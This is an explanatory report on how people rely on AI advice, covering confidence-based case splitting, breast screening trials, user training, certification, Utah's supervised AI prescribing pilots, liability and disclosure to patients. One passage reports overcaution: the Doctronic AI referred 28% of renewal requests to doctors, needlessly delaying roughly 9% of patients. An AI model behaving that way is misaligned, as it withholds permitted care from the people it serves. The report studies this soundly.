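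When an AI system has low confidence in its answer, it can offer two answers instead of one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions about science, facts, long documents and attempts to deceive, choosing those on which the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own.

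On the 122 questions in the final test, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, the AI 37.7%, and people given the two answers 38.3%. With the two answers, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Seeing two answers helped people miss fewer good ones, and did no detectable harm when the AI's first choice was wrong. That compares well with the experiment at Google DeepMind, where a single verdict with reasons made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as over-reliance, because people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. But nobody in their experiment saw only one answer, so it can't show whether two are better than one. A fairer test would add a one-answer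 group and show the two answers in random order.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts on which the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 on graduate-level science, though each figure is based on few questions. Accuracy did not change on the deception questions. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI split up the advice and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

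### Dividing the cases between people and AI

In all the arrangements so far, a person makes the final decision and can reject good advice. A 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, shows how much this can matter. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

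People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when they were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the experiments that measured accuracy, a result below the AI's own means that people overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, as the section on measurement explained, so under-reliance outweighed useful corrections. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better for tasks such as writing. Very few of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

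One simple way to divide the work is to set a confidence threshold. The AI decides every case where its confidence is above the threshold, and a person decides the rest. The doctor with 100 scans was right on 77 with the AI's advice, while the AI alone would have been right on 85. Suppose the doctor instead reads only the 30 scans on which the AI is least confident, without seeing its opinion. If these include four of the five scans that only the doctor gets right and three of the 20 that only the AI gets right, together they get 85 + 4 − 3, or 86, right, and the doctor has 70 fewer scans to read.

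This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If the 30 scans were chosen at random, they would include on average 1.5 that only the doctor gets right and six that only the AI gets right, and the total would fall to 80.5.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem on their full test of 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9%, so giving people those questions and the AI the rest would have scored 77.8%. The best rule they tried for dividing the questions scored 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, and on the deception questions it didn't help predict which answers were right. The participants were not experts, so dividing questions between an AI and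 specialists might work better.

Breast screening provides the best evidence from practice. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in this group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The share of healthy women called back was almost the same in both groups.

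Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, so screening with AI met the trial's criterion for being no worse.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so radiologists could still dismiss a cancer the AI had detected. The AI mainly determined how much human attention each image received, and radiologists could not overrule that. They also saw the AI's marks on suspicious images, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting. A British trial, EDITH, aims to recruit nearly 700,000 women to test whether AI can help one radiologist do work that now takes two.

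Dividing cases between an AI and doctors moves the risk of over-reliance from the person reading the image to whoever sets the threshold for letting the AI decide alone. If the AI starts to fail on images from a new scanner, doctors won't notice the failures in cases they no longer see. A hospital that lets an AI decide some cases alone therefore needs people to read a random sample of those cases.

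### Practice, feedback and training

Experience with a system put people off in the first experiments on algorithm aversion, but it doesn't always. In the third experiment on adjustable predictions, everyone used the model for ten predictions and then learned how far off they had been. More than 80% of each group still chose to use it in some form for the next ten, mostly with adjustments. Unlike people in the earlier experiments, they didn't have to choose between relying on the model completely and not using it at all. Because everyone used the model in the first round, the experiment can't show that trial use itself made people more willing.

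The first few cases people work on with an AI system may matter most. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's Microsoft review of about 50 papers, reports that people form their ideas of what an AI system can do early and that these ideas have lasting effects. A trial period should therefore include a representative mix of cases. If a new tool happens to fail on two of its first three cases, users may judge it by those cases for months.

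Regular feedback can overcome people's initial reluctance to use good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues, people predicted 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall, and could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They became more willing to use it as they saw the results. Feedback isn't always enough, since the students who saw one-line answers from a chatbot kept rejecting them after learning that the answers were right. Feedback also depends on getting a clear result soon. People can check a share price prediction within a day, but may have to wait years to check a cancer prognosis.

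Training people on a system's known failures can reduce their reliance on it across the board, even when the aim is to make reliance more appropriate. He's thesis, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), includes an experiment in which people debugged an AI system that detects fake reviews. He and two colleagues, who published the experiment in 2024, reported that debugging made the 234 participants rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. Seeing its weaknesses so early may have put them off.

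Training seems to work better when it covers an AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In a 2023 study with 225 participants, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI handled well or badly. Participants detected fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were. The second effect directly remedies under-reliance, and it requires less of people than a general instruction to trust the AI more.

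People may also need to practise using such descriptions. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues built a training programme that finds the kinds of case where a person relies on an AI too much or too little, describes them in plain language, and has the person practise on examples. The training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. People who got the same recommendations without the practice became slower and less accurate. The training made no clear difference when people answered questions with a chatbot's help.

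Nobody knows how long most of these effects last, because nearly all the experiments took place in a single session. The little evidence from longer periods is discouraging or ambiguous. The benefit of selected quotations in the DeepMind experiment had faded by a later round, and radiologists came to reject fewer embolism alerts over two years, for unclear reasons.

Even if users remember what they have learned about an AI, an update can make that knowledge out of date. In a 2019 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make an AI more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse, if the new version made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. Users may also under-rely on an AI if an update fixes mistakes they have learned to expect. For example, radiologists who learned that a tool misses small fractures may keep overruling it after an update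 fixes the problem, unless someone tests the new version and retrains them.

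## What can track records, certification and liability rules add?

Track records and certification can show whether an AI system deserves trust, which an interface can't do. Liability rules determine who pays when that trust is misplaced. Few doctors can retest a tool after every update, and most patients couldn't test one, so they depend on other people's checks. These checks reduce under-reliance only if people know about them, and the added reliance is justified only if a bad system would probably have failed the checks.

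### Trust with the right cause

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls a person's trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes that trust. A system is trustworthy in this sense if it can do what the user relies on it to do.

Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often go together. But if a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because of its interface, the doctor would trust it just as much with a worse model. The trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good, although in that case it does no harm.

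Trust can therefore be well calibrated without being warranted. A doctor might correctly expect a tool to be right on 90% of scans, but only because of how its screen looks. If an update lowers the tool's accuracy to 70% but leaves the screen unchanged, the doctor will still expect 90%.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring their trust again. A hospital could give half of its doctors the usual tool and the other half a deliberately weakened version with the same screen, using old scans so that no patient is at risk. If both groups follow the advice equally often, something other than the tool's accuracy is causing their trust. The doctors might be unable to notice the difference in a few dozen scans, though, so they need someone to measure accuracy and tell them.

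When people trust a system because of its results, they are in effect trusting whoever evaluated it. We trust a doctor with a degree from a strict medical school because we assume that a bad student would have failed. A good test of an AI system needs cases like the ones it will handle in use, a correct answer key, and a score that measures what users care about. Passing such a test is better evidence of quality than a reassuring interface, because a designer can add that interface to any system, while a bad system should not be able to pass.

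### What makes patients choose medical AI

Patients respond to information about performance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), at Michigan State University and the University of Michigan, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. Six features of the visits varied at random.

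| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
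| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

People had to pick one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. A visit with a clinician had about a 59% chance and one without a clinician about 41%, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. An AI better than a specialist scored 0.68 points higher on a five-point scale than one worse than a general practitioner, according to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*.

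Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends partly on the range of performance they offered, which included AI worse than a general practitioner. Few clinics would knowingly use such an AI. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room did.

Some of these preferences don't match how well the features indicate quality. Local certification had the smallest effect of the three kinds, although a local check can show whether the system works on a hospital's own patients. A clinician's presence had a large effect, but clinicians often fail to correct wrong AI advice, as earlier sections described. People also liked an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients at least as much as one with undisclosed training data. They may have ignored the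 warning, or assumed that undisclosed data would be just as bad.

The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants how good the AI was. Real patients rarely get this information, and a false claim would probably have persuaded participants just as well. The experiment therefore suggests that good evidence could reduce under-reliance if someone trustworthy produces it.

### Building a track record in stages

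Staged release produces that evidence by letting a system do real work under close supervision. Its operators relax the supervision as results come in. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients photograph their faces and describe their medical history. The AI then scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a doctor.

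Supervision has three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them |
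| All later patients | Doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Doctors resume full review after a severe reaction or critical failure at any stage.

The pilot could help people who now go without treatment. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicine about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. But John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think AI tools could meet the standards for practising medicine alone.

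### What 100 cases without an error prove

Suppose the doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is r, and errors are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − r)^100. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)^100 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

This is the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. An AI that made a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without a mistake.

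| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Utah's threshold allows some disagreement, so the result may be weaker still. If the doctors agreed with exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Not every disagreement is an error, since two good doctors may prefer different creams. The uncertainty is also much greater for small groups. If only ten of the 100 patients had dark skin, a perfect record with them would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

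The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the first 100 and that the doctors notice every error. Doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may accept it too easily, and a bad reaction may appear only weeks later.

A bound of 3% may be good enough for acne creams, whose worst effects are usually redness, dryness or peeling. It would be far too high for a drug that can kill when a doctor prescribes it wrongly. While the AI's record is still too short to prove much, the first stage is useful mainly because doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient.

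The last stage is better at detecting a general decline than at catching individual mistakes. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why supervised results are worth waiting for. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (ICT&health) reports that in the pilot's first months, doctors agreed with 91% of its renewals, or 97% after a second doctor's review. The two tasks differ, so the pilot results don't disprove the earlier figure, but they are the ones that matter to someone renewing a prescription.

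The AI in the pilot was also sometimes too cautious. It referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and clinicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. So in nearly 9% of requests, the patient had to wait for a doctor when the AI could probably have handled the renewal.

Utah has since tightened the rules for that pilot. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards lighter supervision for antidepressants.

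### Who gets the blame

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice may think about blame as well as the patient. Suppose wrongly following unusual AI advice would harm the patient as much as wrongly rejecting it, but the doctor expects four times as much blame for the harm caused by following it. The doctor's threshold for following the advice then rises from a 50% chance that it is right to an 80% chance, so patients miss out on advice that is 60% or 70% likely to be right.

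Liability can also push doctors toward acting on AI alarms. A radiologist who expects three times as much blame for dismissing a true alarm as for acting on a false one has reason to act on any alarm that is more than 25% likely to be right, whether or not that is best for the patient.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that both pressures are real but that the fear of following AI may be exaggerated. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four accounts of a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, people judged doctors who rejected the advice and gave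 standard care no less harshly than those who accepted it.

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people judged a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed the bleed too, about 50% sided with the patient, but the difference from the 56% could be due to chance. People blamed the radiologist less for disagreeing with the AI when they learned how often its alarms were false.

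That last result suggests a use for track records in court. A radiologist who dismisses 20 alarms, 19 of them false, may have acted sensibly every time, but the jury hears only about the one that was real. Telling jurors the tool's false alarm rate lets them judge the decision by what the radiologist could have known. However, mock jurors answer alone and with nothing at stake, while real juries discuss the evidence. Rumours about lawsuits may also influence doctors more than jurors' actual behaviour does.

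Irlenbusch describes a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Other people may use AI to avoid blame. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, people were more lenient towards someone whose task went wrong if that person had delegated it to a machine, but not if they had delegated it to another person. Simply making users more accountable could therefore reduce careless reliance while increasing under-reliance among experts.

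Utah leaves responsibility with the company and a named doctor. Every prescription is issued under a doctor's licence, the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. These rules give patients some protection even if they don't understand the AI, and give an insurer a reason to examine the error rate before setting a price. They are less comfortable for the doctor, who in the last stage is responsible for prescriptions that may not have been checked by anyone. A doctor could reasonably ask for a larger sample or refuse the role.

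### Telling people that AI is involved

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them when AI is used in their care (*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 2026). But 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether providers use it.

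Telling patients that a doctor uses AI can put them off, though. *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* (HealthDay, 2025) describes an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues in which 1,276 adults rated fictitious family doctors from advertisements. Participants rated doctors who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) reports that this held even when the doctors used AI only for administration.

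Irlenbusch cites the same effect outside medicine. In a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, drivers responded 11% less often when a voice chatbot began by disclosing that it was an AI. But disclosure can attract people who expect worse treatment from a human. When a technology recruiter told applicants that an AI would evaluate them, the share of women who completed their applications rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men.

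Hiding the use of AI to avoid these reactions is a poor way to reduce under-reliance, since so many people want to be told about it. A clinic that hides it may get more patients to accept good care, but it also takes away their chance to refuse, ask for a second opinion or mention something the AI could not know. Patients who find out later may also distrust the clinic about other things.

A better remedy is to give people details about the AI, because they can't judge its quality from the statement "we use AI". In Zhu and colleagues' (2026) experiments on labels for medical AI, people were more inclined to trust and use a device when its label covered its performance, its regulatory approval, how a provider oversees it and what it adds to usual care. Information about data privacy and safety procedures had less influence. A clinic could tell patients that an AI reads each scan before a radiologist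 does, how many cancers the AI and the radiologist each find alone, and who makes the final decision.

Clinics also have to decide how much to disclose. In the Pew survey, 81% wanted to know if AI helps make a diagnosis, and 56% if it schedules appointments. If a clinic uses the same notice for both, patients may stop reading it, as users do with blanket warnings in chatbots.

### Seals and marketing

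A seal of approval is useful evidence only if bad systems rarely get one. Suppose half of the diagnostic tools on the market are good. If a certifier passes 90% of the good tools and 20% of the bad ones, 82% of certified tools are good, so patients have good reason to prefer them. If the certifier passes 90% of both, only half of certified tools are good, the same as without certification. The seal could look identical in both cases and raise trust by the same amount.

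In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic's name increased the chance that people would choose a visit exactly as much as FDA approval did, although they weren't told what either organisation had checked. Their response was reasonable, because the Mayo Clinic has a strong medical reputation. But this means a company could gain much of the benefit of certification by paying for a famous name, whether or not its system had passed a demanding test.

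People can also mistake a regulator's permission for an endorsement. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026) states that the pilot is not an endorsement of the company's AI. Yet Nolla's founder, Luis Wenus, promoted the product as the "first ever end-to-end AI doctor", according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. The system can choose among only eight acne treatments. The company says that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That figure is more informative than the slogan, but patients would still need to know who chose the cases and how serious the disagreements were.

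A useful certificate would state which version of the system was tested and on which patients, how often the system was wrong, and how doctors did on the same cases. It would expire when the company made a substantial change to the model. Most patients would never read it, but a hospital, an insurer or a journalist could, and could warn everyone else if it gave no good reason to trust the system.
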